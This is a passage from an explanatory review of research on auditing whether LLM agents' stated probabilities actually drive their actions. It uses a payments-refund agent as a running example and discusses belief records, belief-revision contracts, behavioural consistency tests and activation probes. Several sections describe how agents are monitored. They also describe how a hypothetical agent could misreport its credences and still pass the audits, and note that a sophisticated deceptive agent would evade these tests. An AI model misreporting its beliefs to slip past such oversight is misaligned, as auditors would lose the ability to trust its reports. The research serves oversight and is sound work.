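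He and colleagues report that their monitor detected departures better than AgentSpec, the rule-based comparison. They ran AgentSpec under its default protocol, so the result shows that its defaults do not carry over to rewritten goals, but it does not show how well rules written for these tasks would do. A rule such as "Refund only the charge named in the complaint" would stop the payments agent in the example above, but its author would have to foresee that particular departure, and the agent could depart from its task in many other ways.

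Reading for meaning also has limits. He and colleagues' monitor had a median F1 of only 18.2% on the 87 runs that seemed to stay on task. It did much better on desktop tasks, where completion is easy to see, than on reading and reasoning tasks.

### Explicit belief records

The third option is to write the belief down and make actions depend on the written record. Either ordinary software or the model can read the record and pick the action. With software, the action is certain to depend on the record, but the record may not match what the model would conclude. The model, on the other hand, may pick an action without using the record.

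Credo (Lu, Crotty and Çetintemel, 2026) is of the first kind. It manages systems that retrieve documents and use them to answer questions. A database stores each belief as a value with a confidence, for example that the retrieved evidence is "incorrect" with a confidence of at least 0.8. Simple rules, classifiers or language models supply these beliefs. Policies in the same database determine how the question-answering system runs. One policy discards evidence that is probably incorrect and searches again with a different method, and another uses a stronger model for complex questions.

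A payments agent's belief record could give a confidence of 0.79 that a charge is a duplicate, and a policy could require a ledger query when that confidence is below 0.98. This threshold makes sense only if the recorded confidence behaves like a probability, and a number generated by a language model may not.

In Credo, the choice of search method or model depends on the belief record by design, because the components simply receive their settings. The answer doesn't depend on the record in the same way, since a language model still writes the answer from the question and the evidence. Lu and colleagues demonstrate Credo but do not evaluate it. They did test 18 fixed configurations on 100 financial questions, and found that changing the search method alone could move accuracy from 72% to 45%. This is a reason to choose settings carefully, but it doesn't show that Credo chooses them well.

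Agent-BRACE, by contrast, lets a policy model choose the action. The model sees only the written belief and the latest observation, so earlier events can affect the action only through the written belief. This ties the action to the belief more closely than a memory file does when the model can also see the full transcript. However, the policy model might still act on the latest observation alone. For example, if the latest message is an angry complaint, the agent might pay regardless of the written belief.

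### Contracts for changing a belief

The other two proposals control how the record changes. *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (Alqithami, 2026) addresses groups of agents that talk one another into changing their answers without new evidence. Under a contract, a separate program called a router keeps each agent's credences over a fixed list of hypotheses. The contract lists, in order of priority, which kinds of evidence permit which changes, and includes a fallback for when none arrives. Evidence must be in a form the router can validate, such as a signed tool result.

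In Alqithami's example, an agent has a credence of 0.6 that a news claim is true. Another agent replies that everyone agrees it is false, but provides no evidence. The router applies the fallback, which moves the credence a tenth of the way towards 0.5, so it becomes 0.59. Later, a validated citation contradicts the claim. The contract then divides the odds by four:

0.59 / (0.59 + 4 × 0.41) ≈ 0.265

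The agent's answer changes from true to false, and the router stores a certificate that identifies the rule and the evidence behind the change. Alqithami proves that under a contract like this, messages without valid evidence can never change which hypothesis ranks highest or make the agent more confident in it. If a customer repeated the same complaint ten times, the payments agent's credence in a duplicate would not rise.

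The guarantee covers the router's record and the answers the router accepts. Alqithami points out that the router does not directly constrain the model's private reasoning. A valid signature doesn't guarantee that the evidence is relevant or correct. In one experiment with 3,000 cases and no valid evidence, the agents' answers stayed the same, as the contract requires. In another, with 200 scientific claims and real evidence available, accuracy was 53.0% with contracts, 49.0% in the "raw" condition and 61.5% with clean retrieved documents. Compared with the raw condition, the contracts improved 20 answers and made 12 worse, a difference that chance could explain. The router therefore makes accepted answers depend on the record, but there is little evidence that this improves them.

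The other proposal, *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), stores more about each belief: its strength, its uncertainty, the evidence for it, the reliability of its source, and its vulnerability to manipulation. A language model proposes changes to this record, and a filter called a cognitive firewall rejects large changes that exploit a vulnerable belief without enough evidence. If a customer flatters the payments agent into believing in a duplicate, the filter should reject the change, but it should accept one supported by a ledger entry.

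The filter's designers first support the idea with simulations, but they chose the rules by which the simulated beliefs change, so the filter's success there is unsurprising. An early prototype provides better evidence. On 1,013 cases of deception involving images and text, a small OpenAI model acting as judge, GPT-4o mini, rated 67.9% of a model's direct responses as unsafe. With the filter, 8.2% remained unsafe, and the filter wrongly blocked 1.0% of harmless cases. In 400 attacks on agents with tools or memory, the agents picked the attacker's tool 6.5% of the time without the filter, and the filter stopped all of these choices.

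These figures show that a filter can block bad actions, but not that the model uses the record to choose what to do, because the filter can block a tool call whether or not the model has read the stored belief. To test that, someone would have to turn off the filter, change only one entry, such as lowering the credence in a duplicate from 0.97 to 0.3, and see whether the change affects whether the agent tries to pay.

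## Testing whether stated beliefs explain choices

Most deployed agents have no belief record that an auditor could edit. But an auditor can still ask an agent for a probability, watch what it does, and check over many cases whether an agent that held the reported beliefs could have made those choices.

A single case rarely shows whether an agent's stated beliefs explain its choices. An agent that issues a refund without a check may be very confident that the refund is due, or it may place little weight on avoiding wrong refunds. The auditor therefore needs conditions that an honest agent would meet whatever its utilities are.

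### What would count as a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for when a representation inside a model counts as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe their work as putting the "use" criterion into practice. In their version, a reported belief has to account for what the agent does.

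Interpretationists, who define belief by how well it predicts actions, would say that passing such tests is most of what it means to have a belief. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic can accept every result and still deny that the model believes anything. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) similarly concedes that a model's logically coherent answers show belief only if we accept question-answering as a measure of it.

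The sceptic's objection makes little difference to most audits. A payments company wants to know whether a report of "95%" helps predict what the agent will do, and it can find that out without settling what belief is. The objection matters more if the company wants to accuse the agent of lying, because a lie has to contradict something the agent believes.

### Whether the action adds information

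For each case, Yamin and colleagues collect the evidence, the model's reported probability, the model's action and the true state, which the model never sees. They ask for the probability and the action in separate context windows, so that the report cannot influence the action. Researchers who study people can't easily do this, since a person who has just stated a probability remembers it.

They then ask whether any agent from a broad class could have held the reported beliefs and acted this way. An agent in this class chooses the probabilities q of its actions so as to maximise

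Σₐ qₐ · EU(a) − C(q)

where C is a penalty that makes some mixtures of actions more costly than others. One choice of C gives an agent that usually picks the best action but errs more often when the options are close. Another gives an agent that trades utility against staying close to a default policy, as many methods for training LLMs do. The agent therefore doesn't have to be perfectly rational. The one firm restriction is that its utilities depend only on the action and the state. If they could also depend on the evidence, we could explain any refund by saying that the agent likes to refund complaints with exactly that wording.

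The first test is whether the action helps predict the true state once the report is known. Suppose the payments agent reports a 0.80 probability of a duplicate charge for each of 100 complaints, and 80 turn out to be duplicates. It refunds 50 of the charges and checks the other 50. If each group contains 40 duplicates, the choice to refund or check was unrelated to the truth, given the report. If 49 of the refunded charges and 31 of the checked ones are duplicates, the agent was acting on evidence that it left out of its report. For example, it might refund at once when the customer attaches a receipt but ignore receipts when it states a probability.

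The test works without any knowledge of the agent's utilities because, for every agent in the class, the evidence affects the action only through the belief. Once the belief p is fixed, the probability of each action is fixed too, and any remaining variation is chance:

Pr(a | p, state) = qₐ(p) = Pr(a | p)

Different utilities would change how often the agent refunds when it reports 0.80, but they could not make duplicates more common among those refunds than among the checks. The reports don't have to be accurate, so an agent that is consistently overconfident can pass the test.

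The test detects hidden information only if it is related to the outcome. Suppose the agent refunds angry customers and checks calm ones, and anger is unrelated to whether a charge was duplicated. Duplicates will then be equally common in both groups, and the agent will pass. An auditor who suspects that anger influences refunds has to test separately whether it predicts them among complaints with the same reported credence.

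### Whether choices move with the belief

Yamin and colleagues' other test is whether the agent shifts towards the appropriate actions as its reported credence rises. For each action, let d be its utility if the charge is a duplicate minus its utility if it is not. With the company's losses, d is 100 for a refund, 0 for a check and −20 for a refusal. We then average d over the agent's actions at each level of reported credence:

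m(p) = Σₐ qₐ(p) · dₐ

As p rises, m must never fall for any agent in the class, and it must rise whenever the mixture of actions changes. This is the two-state case of a condition called cyclic monotonicity. The table shows a made-up agent that meets it.

| Reported credence | Refuse | Check | Refund | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 10% | 0% | −18 |
| 0.50 | 10% | 85% | 5% | 3 |
| 0.95 | 0% | 60% | 40% | 40 |

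If we don't know the utilities, we can search for values of d that make m rise. Yamin and colleagues rescale d to run from 0 to 1, then use a linear program to make the smallest step between neighbouring levels as large as possible. For the agent in the table, the best values are 0 for a refusal, 0.3 for a check and 1 for a refund, which make the smallest step 0.275. A positive result means some utilities explain the choices strictly. Zero means m can stay level but cannot rise at every step where the choices change, and a negative result means no utilities fit.

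This freedom makes the test lenient. An agent that refunds charges it considers genuine and refuses to refund those it considers duplicates would pass, because the search would find utilities that favor refunding genuine charges. A company that knows which outcomes it prefers should therefore also calculate m with its own utilities.

### What a pass proves

Yamin and colleagues prove that no test using only reports, actions and outcomes can be stronger than the two conditions together, unless it makes assumptions about utilities. Both conditions hold if and only if there is an agent whose true belief equals its report and whose reports, actions and outcomes have exactly the same statistical pattern as those observed. The proof needs a slightly looser requirement on the penalty C.

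A pass therefore means that the data don't contradict the reports. It provides the weakest evidence when an agent's behaviour never varies. If the payments agent checks every complaint, its actions add no information and m stays constant, so it meets both conditions whatever numbers it reports.

An agent can also pass while misreporting its credences. Suppose the agent has the company's utilities but always reports half its real credence. It refunds when its real credence exceeds 0.98, which it reports as 0.49, and refuses when its real credence is below 0.10, which it reports as 0.05. An honest agent would use 0.49 and 0.05 as its real thresholds if it assigned a loss of 40 to a wrong refusal, about 4 to a wrong refund and 2 to a check. Both agents pass, and we can't tell them apart by their choices.

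Comparing reports with outcomes helps the auditor only a little. When the halving agent reports 0.49, the charge is a duplicate about 98% of the time, so the auditor can see that the report is too low. But an honest agent with poorly calibrated beliefs would produce the same figures. Yamin and colleagues also note that their tests would not catch deliberate deception by a sufficiently sophisticated agent.

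### Results on medical diagnosis

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to four diagnostic tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5, counting GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and GPT-5 with high reasoning as two models. In each case, the model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They used 200 cases for each task and repeated each case five times.

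All 16 combinations of task and model failed the first test. To see how much this mattered, Yamin and colleagues trained one statistical model to predict the diagnosis from the reported probability alone and another to predict it from the probability and the action. The table shows how much the action reduced the prediction error, averaged over the four tasks.

| Model | Reduction in error from knowing the action |
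|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% |

The results varied widely between tasks. The action was most informative for heart disease, where it reduced the error by 22.4% for DeepSeek R1 and 9.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. In four of the 16 combinations, it didn't improve the prediction. On average, the improvement was small for the strongest models, but a company could not assume that this holds for its own task.

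Some of these failures may come from noise in the reports. When Yamin and colleagues repeated a question, the answers had an average standard deviation of about 0.10. If the report and the action are both imperfect readings of one underlying belief, the action will add information beyond the report even if the model is honest, just as a second thermometer adds information to the first. Adjusting the reports for overconfidence did not eliminate the failures, but such adjustments don't remove random noise.

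The results on monotonicity were better. Nine combinations passed strictly, and six more were consistent with the weaker version, including all four for diabetes. Only Llama 4 Scout on fever clearly violated it. DeepSeek R1 had the largest average margin (0.112), and Llama's (0.074) was slightly above that of GPT-5 with high reasoning (0.063), so the strongest models did not stand out.

Yamin and colleagues also tested coherence. They asked models for the probability of a condition, its probability given each possible value of some further fact about the patient, and the probability of each value. The first probability should equal the average of the conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each value is. The models usually missed this equality by much more than a statistical model trained on the true probabilities, and those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily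 do well on this one. An agent's reported probabilities can therefore guide its actions without obeying the laws of probability. When the prompt said that estimates would be scored by squared error, Llama's reports shifted by 0.22 on average, about twice their normal variation, while the other models' reports barely changed.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder treat every answer, including the reported probability, as an imperfect reading of the same latent belief, a credence z, which allows for noise in the reports. If this single number lets an observer predict how the model will answer other questions about the same case, they consider "belief" a useful description of it.

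The models were given 500 cases in each of three domains. They had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a game of Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average. For each case, the models had to give a numerical probability, two multiple-choice judgements of likelihood and 13 yes-or-no decisions.

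A flexible enough formula could encode any behaviour at all in one number, so they kept the link between belief and decision simple. For each yes-or-no question,

logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0

where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)). Because β is positive, a higher belief always makes "yes" more likely. The model is equally likely to answer yes or no when logit(z) = −α/β, which gives its inferred threshold, and β indicates how sharply it switches. The reported probability fixes the scale, because the formula assumes that reports are correct readings of z on average.

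For example, suppose two payments agents both have a threshold of 0.98 for refunds, but one has a β of 4 and the other a β of 0.5. They would refund with these probabilities:

| Latent belief in a duplicate | β = 4 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | almost 0 | 9% |
| 0.79 | almost 0 | 22% |
| 0.97 | 16% | 45% |
| 0.997 | over 99.9% | 72% |

Both agents' refunds depend on their beliefs, but only the first could be trusted with money.

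Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on some cases. On new ones, they inferred z from the model's probability judgements and used it to predict its decisions, then inferred z from its decisions to predict its probability judgements. For the strongest of the nine models, the predictions put two cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time (guessing would give 50%) and explained 60% to 90% of the variance. The weaker models scored much lower, and scores tended to rise with general capability. Adding a second latent number or a more flexible curve didn't improve the predictions.

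They also predicted decisions in a domain and a format not used in the fitting. For the strongest models, the predictions explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance. This is better evidence of a shared belief than success on familiar questions, because the formula couldn't have been fitted to habits specific to the new task.

For the best models, one reported probability achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers together, so an auditor of a strong model may not need to ask all 16 questions. The weaker models' reports predicted their choices noticeably less well, and some of these models also had trouble with the format. Llama 3.1 70B gave usable answers to all 16 questions in only 63% of the Werewolf cases, and Smolin and Wilder excluded the other cases.

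### Instructed thresholds and framing

Twelve of the 13 decisions came with instructions about when to say yes, in three equivalent forms. The model might read that it should screen a patient if the probability of kidney disease is at least 10%, that missing a case is nine times as bad as an unnecessary screening, or that a bet wins nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not. All three imply a threshold of 10%. Other versions implied thresholds of 5%, 20% and 33.3%.

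Smolin and Wilder compare the inferred thresholds with the instructed ones for three models. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, came closest to following the instructions, and the form of the question had little effect on it. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B, smaller open models, were progressively further off, and their thresholds depended on the wording. Models often demanded a higher probability before saying yes when the question was about a bet. (That could reflect risk aversion, which needn't be irrational.)

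They conclude that even the weaker models have something like degrees of belief, but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities. With the same internal degree of belief, a model can report 60% in one format and refuse to bet at good odds in another. The payments agent could therefore behave differently when told "refund above 0.98" than when told the three losses, even though the two instructions are equivalent.

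### Different reasoning, different beliefs

Smolin and Wilder also had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case five separate times. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. Which piece of reasoning the model was continuing accounted for about half of the variation in its answers to a case. Decisions were generally easier to predict from probabilities given after the same reasoning than from those given after different reasoning about the same case.

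An agent that reasons before answering may reach different beliefs when asked for its report and its action in separate contexts. If the payments agent reaches a belief of 0.70 in one context and 0.99 in the other, its report of 0.70 and its immediate refund may each match the belief it reached in that context. This could explain some of the failures that Yamin and colleagues found, since they also ran models that reason before they answer. An auditor can avoid the problem by letting the agent reason first, copying the transcript, and asking for the report in one copy and the action in the other.

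### Models that bet against themselves

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, reach a much less favourable conclusion. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a warm-up, the models had $100 to bet on a fair coin at a market price of 25% or 75%. Six of the seven always chose the favourable side, so they could do the basic task.

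In the main experiment, the models gave their confidence that real events would happen, then bet on the same events at prices from the forecasting site Metaculus. No model bet on the side favoured by its own confidence in more than 79% of cases, and the GPT models bet on the opposite side more often than not. When told to maximise logarithmic utility, most models placed bets that were further from the best bet, given their own confidence, than not betting at all would have been.

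The way Pal and colleagues measured confidence may account for some of this inconsistency. In one method, they asked the model for a "T" or an "F" and read off the probability it gave to each letter. A model with a credence of 0.6 might answer "T" almost every time, which this method would record as a confidence near 1. If the market price is 0.8, the model should bet against the event, but the recorded confidence implies that it should bet for it. This method was also the least well calibrated of the ones they used. But it doesn't explain why the models also bet inconsistently with the probabilities they stated in words.

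Another complication is that the models see the market price when they bet, but the sample prompt for measuring confidence doesn't mention it. A forecaster who says 0.7 and then learns that the market price is 0.4 has a reason to move towards 0.4. That would normally shrink the bet without reversing it. But if the model simply adopts the market price, neither side of the bet has an advantage, and its choice of side means little. The models did choose consistently, since their bets under two different utility functions had a correlation of about 90%. Something stable other than the confidence Pal and colleagues measured was therefore guiding the bets.

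Their second experiment is closer to the payments agent's decision to check. The models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool, described as reliable, if they were unsure. Pal and colleagues measured whether searches became less common as confidence rose, without assuming any particular threshold. On their scale from −1 to 1, most scores were positive but well below 1, and the scores for Mistral's stated confidence and Llama 3.1 8B's letter probabilities were close to 0. A payments agent with a score near 0 would open the ledger about as often when it was sure as when it wasn't.

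In a third experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. The GPT models were the most likely to stand by confident answers and give up uncertain ones, while the Gemini models did no better than the small open models. Across all experiments, consistency correlated with task performance at 0.51 on average, but with calibration at only 0.17. With seven models these correlations are imprecise, but they don't support trusting a well-calibrated model to act on its confidence.

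Two later papers looked at models that could withhold an answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that stated confidence was often informative, yet models kept answering when the penalty for a mistake was high. A simple rule for withholding answers based on the models' stated confidence would have avoided large losses. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four non-reasoning models answer, state their confidence and then decide whether to commit to the answer. Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. It was therefore related to the model's choice, but it may reflect commitment to an answer rather than how likely the answer is to be true.

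### Role-players who mispredict themselves

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) studies models that play human characters in the Trust Game. One player receives $10 and decides how much to send to another. The amount is tripled before it reaches the recipient, who decides how much to return. Before the game, the researchers asked each model how traits such as age or openness would affect the amount a person sends. They then had the model play 50 characters and compared its predictions with the results.

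The median correlation between the predicted and actual rankings ranged from 0 to 0.83, depending on the model and the question. Explaining the game before asking for predictions did not help overall. Showing a model its own predictions before it played raised the correlation from 0.50 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.40 to 1.00 for Llama 3.1 8B, but lowered it from 0.40 to about 0 for Gemma 2 27B. The models also had to forecast what a single character would send over six rounds, and their errors mostly grew the further ahead they forecast.

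The rankings are a noisy measure. For a trait with two values, such as US citizenship, the correlation can only be 1 or −1. Some other traits made so little difference to the amounts sent that chance could determine the order.

The study also uses "belief" in a different sense. A prediction that older people will send more money is a forecast of how the model will play its characters, whereas a credence in a duplicate is about a fact that the right action depends on. The equivalent test for the payments agent would be to ask it, "How often will you refund customers who attach receipts?" and compare the answer with its logs. An agent could answer that question very inaccurately and still act correctly on every credence it reports.

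### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Most capable models | What counts as the belief | What counts as a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamin and colleagues | GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 | A reported probability | The action adds no information, and choices move with the report |
| Smolin and Wilder | GPT-5.6 Terra | A number inferred from several answers | The number predicts the other answers |
| Pal and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o | A stated probability, the probability of an answer, or agreement between repeated answers | Bets are close to the best bet, and searches and retractions fall as confidence rises |
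| Mannekote and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 2 27B | A forecast of a character's behaviour | The forecast comes true in the simulation |

The findings probably conflict partly because the studies tested different models. Smolin and Wilder found that coherence rises with capability, and their strongest models are much newer than those in the betting and Trust Game studies. But capability can't fully explain the conflict, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than far smaller models in the same experiments.

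The two papers also use different standards of success. Smolin and Wilder's main analysis fits a separate threshold for each question, so a model can score highly while using the wrong threshold. If the payments agent always refunded above 0.60, its latent belief would predict its refunds almost perfectly, but at a credence of 0.61 each refund would lose 39 on average. The same behaviour would fail in Pal and colleagues' betting experiment, which compares each action with the best one. But their search experiment is more like the monotonicity test, and its results were also only moderate.

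The tasks also differ. A question about one patient supplies all the evidence at once, while a bet on a future event adds a market price, and the model must work out which side is underpriced. The two studies share no models, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the tasks. For now, good results on diagnosis are a reason to expect a strong model's reports to be informative about refunds, but the company has to test this on its own complaints.

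### Auditing the payments agent

An auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Collect several hundred complaints for which the truth is now known. Stop each transcript before the agent opens the ledger, because afterwards nearly every credence will be close to 0 or 1. Include complaints where the receipt and the ledger disagree.
2. Let the agent reason about each complaint, then copy the transcript. In one copy, ask for the probability of a duplicate. In the other, let the agent act, with a refund tool that moves no real money. Repeat this several times to measure the noise.
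3. Predict from the reports which charges were duplicates, then add the agent's actions and see whether the predictions improve on complaints held back for the purpose.
4. Among complaints with similar reports, see whether receipts, anger or the length of the message predict a refund.
5. Group the complaints by reported credence and calculate m with the company's utilities. It should rise from one group to the next wherever the agent's choices change.
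6. Find the credences at which the agent switches from refusing to checking and from checking to refunding, and compare them with 0.10 and 0.98.

The upper threshold needs special care because models tend to report round numbers. In the earlier example with free notices, the agent should check after two reports of a duplicate (a credence of 0.97) and refund after three (0.997). If it does that but says "95%" both times, its actions will contain information that its stated credences don't, and it will fail step 3 only because it rounds. The auditor should ask for odds or for tenths of a percent before drawing conclusions from that failure.

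Suppose the agent passes steps 3 to 5 but refunds half of the complaints for which it reports 0.90. The auditor should find out what share of the refunded charges were duplicates. If 99% were, refunding was the right choice by the company's figures, and the problem is that the agent's reports are too low. If only 90% were, each refund lost 10 on average where a check would have lost 2. Either the agent gives less weight to wrong refunds than the company does, or it was more confident than it reported. The auditor can then change the loss stated in the prompt for a wrong refund and see whether the switching point moves. If it doesn't, the agent is not using the stated losses, and more accurate reports would not fix its refunds.

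## Measuring beliefs inside the model

An auditor who can run the model on their own computers can train a probe to read its activations while the agent works on a complaint. The probe may reveal evidence that the agent leaves out of its reports.

### What a probe shows

To build a probe for the payments agent, the auditor runs it on several thousand complaints for which the truth is known. Each time, they save the activations just before the agent acts. They then train a small classifier to predict from those numbers whether the charge was a duplicate. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which calculates

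p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the list of activations, and training chooses the weights w and the constant b. If p is accurate on complaints that the auditor kept out of the training, the activations contain information about whether the charge is a duplicate.

The agent may not use the information that the probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, points out that such information may be left over from earlier processing. For example, the model may encode that a receipt is attached because it has read the message. A probe can use that to predict duplicates even if the agent ignores receipts and bases refunds on how angry the customer sounds. The auditor also trained the probe on the truth rather than on the model's opinion, so the probe finds the best available predictor of the truth, whether or not the model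 draws the same conclusion.

To test whether a model uses some information, researchers remove or change that information and see whether the output changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as a word's part of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model. They found that how accurately a probe could read a property was unrelated to how much the model's predictions depended on it.

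In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, which they had told to answer factual questions incorrectly. They split the activations into thousands of features and ranked these by how heavily the probe weighted them and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed, while removing features only on the probe's list changed 6% and removing random features changed 1%. The contrast was weaker when they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half (12.2% against 8.5%). The features the probe weighted most heavily were therefore a poor guide to what the model used, but they were not irrelevant.

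Probes can also miss information that affects a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models in which swapping some activations changed the model's count of objects, even though probes could read little about the count from those activations. An auditor who finds no trace of a receipt in one layer therefore can't conclude that receipts have no effect.

### The grid world

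Okcu and colleagues combined probes with an estimate of what the agent wants. In their 9 × 9 grid, gpt-oss-20b must collect a key and unlock a door to reach a goal. The state consists of the agent's position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open, which gives 142 possible states. At each step, the prompt shows the current grid and whether the agent has the key, but no earlier moves. The agent reasons and then moves left, right, up or down. The main data are 3,194 of these decisions from 200 runs. For comparison, the researchers also gave the model the same prompts and forced it to choose a move without reasoning.

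They trained separate probes for position, key and door, multiplied the three probabilities and rescaled the results to cover only valid states. The resulting decoded belief assigns a probability to each state.

They estimated the agent's values by inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from choices to the preferences that would explain them. Each state s has a value g(s), calculated from the activations that go with that state. If T(s, a) is the state that action a leads to, the method assumes that

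Pr(a | s) is proportional to exp(g(T(s, a)))

so the agent usually, but not always, moves to the neighbouring state it values most. Training adjusts g until the formula predicts the agent's moves as well as it can. The resulting values describe what the agent's choices seem to favour, which may differ from what the task rewards.

### Splitting regret in two

Let U(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s, and let E be the average over states, weighted by the decoded belief. The expected regret of the agent's action a is the amount it loses compared with choosing the best action in every state:

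Δ = E[maxₐ′ U(s, a′)] − E[U(s, a)]

An agent that doesn't know the state can't choose this way, so part of the regret isn't a mistake. Okcu and colleagues separate the two parts by comparing both terms with the best single action under the belief:

- Belief-action gap: R = maxₐ′ E[U(s, a′)] − E[U(s, a)]
- Value of perfect information: I = E[maxₐ′ U(s, a′)] − maxₐ′ E[U(s, a′)]

The middle term cancels when we add them, so Δ = R + I exactly.

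Suppose a probe gives the payments agent a credence of 0.9 in a duplicate, and we use the company's losses as values.

| | Duplicate (0.9) | Not a duplicate (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0 | −100 | −10 |
| Refuse | −20 | 0 | −18 |
| Check, then act on the result | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Best action in each state | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent refunds, its expected regret is 10. Checking would have been better by 8, so R = 8. The remaining 2 is I, the expected regret the agent would have even if it made the best choice given its belief. If it checks, R = 0 and its expected regret is 2.

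The result depends on the probe's accuracy. If the belief that drives the agent is 0.99, a refund is the best action and the true gap is 0. A probe error of 0.09 then makes the agent appear to have made a mistake worth 8.

### The gap before and after reasoning

For the 3,194 decisions, Okcu and colleagues found the following averages. Entropy measures how widely the decoded belief spreads over the possible states.

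| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret (Δ) | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap (R) | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information (I) | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the gap fell by 43%, but the decoded belief became less precise. On states excluded from the probes' training data, the most likely position was within one cell of the true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% afterwards. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the actions more consistent with the belief without making the belief more precise.

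However, a less certain decoded belief can reduce the gap even if the agent's choices don't improve. Suppose an agent can only refund or refuse, and either mistake loses 10. If it refuses when the probe gives a credence of 0.95 that a refund is correct, its expected loss is 9.5, compared with 0.5 for a refund, so the regret R is 9 and the value of information I is 0.5. If the probe instead gives 0.6, the same refusal has R = 2 and I = 4. The gap is also lower and the entropy is higher.

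The values complicate the comparison too. The researchers fitted one set of values to the actions chosen before reasoning and another to those chosen after it. On new states, the first set predicted 29.2% of actions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four, and the second predicted 45.2%. Values that explain the actions better tend to make those actions look more consistent. Measuring both sets of actions against the same belief and values would show how much of the improvement is real.

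The prompt displays the agent's position, so it would also be odd for the agent to be unsure of it. In 15 states, the researchers asked the model whether each neighbouring cell was blocked, and it was right every time. Probes for the same facts were right 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the direction. The spread in the decoded belief may therefore come from information missing from the few tokens the probes read, rather than from the agent's own uncertainty.

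### When the action is settled

To find when the agent settled on a move, Okcu and colleagues interrupted its reasoning at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions and forced it to choose. The probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. They define the commitment point as the point after which the preferred move never changes. The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning, after an average of six changes in the preferred move.

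The model's reports about the grid rarely changed when its preferred move did. In a smaller sample, the researchers asked six questions about the current state after each sentence of reasoning. Across 682 changes in the preferred move, the correctness of any answer changed only 14 times. In 66 of the 161 cases where the model switched from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. The questions covered the key, the door and the neighbouring walls, so the model may have changed its view of something else, such as which route was shortest.

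Two other papers report similar patterns. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), the same model solved maths problems, and the steps after its answer had settled did not seem to influence that answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b. On easier questions that mostly required recall, probes could predict the final answer long before a second model could identify it from the written reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the probes' accuracy started much lower and rose gradually. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning revealed the answer at nearly the same rate as the probes on these questions, but gpt-oss-120b still showed a clear difference. Early commitment therefore also occurs in large models, but it depends on the difficulty of the task.

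The payments agent may already have settled on a refund by the time it writes "the ledger shows two charges" near the end of its reasoning. An auditor would learn more by making the agent choose just before it reads the ledger and again just after.

### Changing the text and changing the activations

Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the agent's choice. In one experiment, they took the prompt from one decision and added the first part of the reasoning from a second decision, which had ended in a different move. The model gave the second decision's move an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the first decision's move only 0.13 to 0.17.

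A single sentence could have a similar effect. The researchers added a remark that, on a second look, the model's second choice was the correct move. When the model's probability for the move it would otherwise have made was below 0.7, it switched every time. When that probability was 0.95 or above, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases. New text can therefore still change an action that would otherwise have been settled.

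Editing the activations had much less effect. The researchers edited them at up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning so far, where a probe could measure fairly well how decided the model was.

| Edit to the activations | Share of cases in which the model chose the intended move |
|---|---|
| Add a direction associated with the move | 3.6% |
| Add a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| Replace a small part with activations from another decision | 0% |
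| Replace all of it with activations from another decision | 20.8% |

This is a good example of information that a probe can read but that gives researchers little control. As Okcu and colleagues acknowledge, the model may still use the information, since other edits might work. The comparison was also uneven, because borrowed reasoning can be hundreds of tokens long, while an edit to 12 tokens leaves the rest of the text available to the model.

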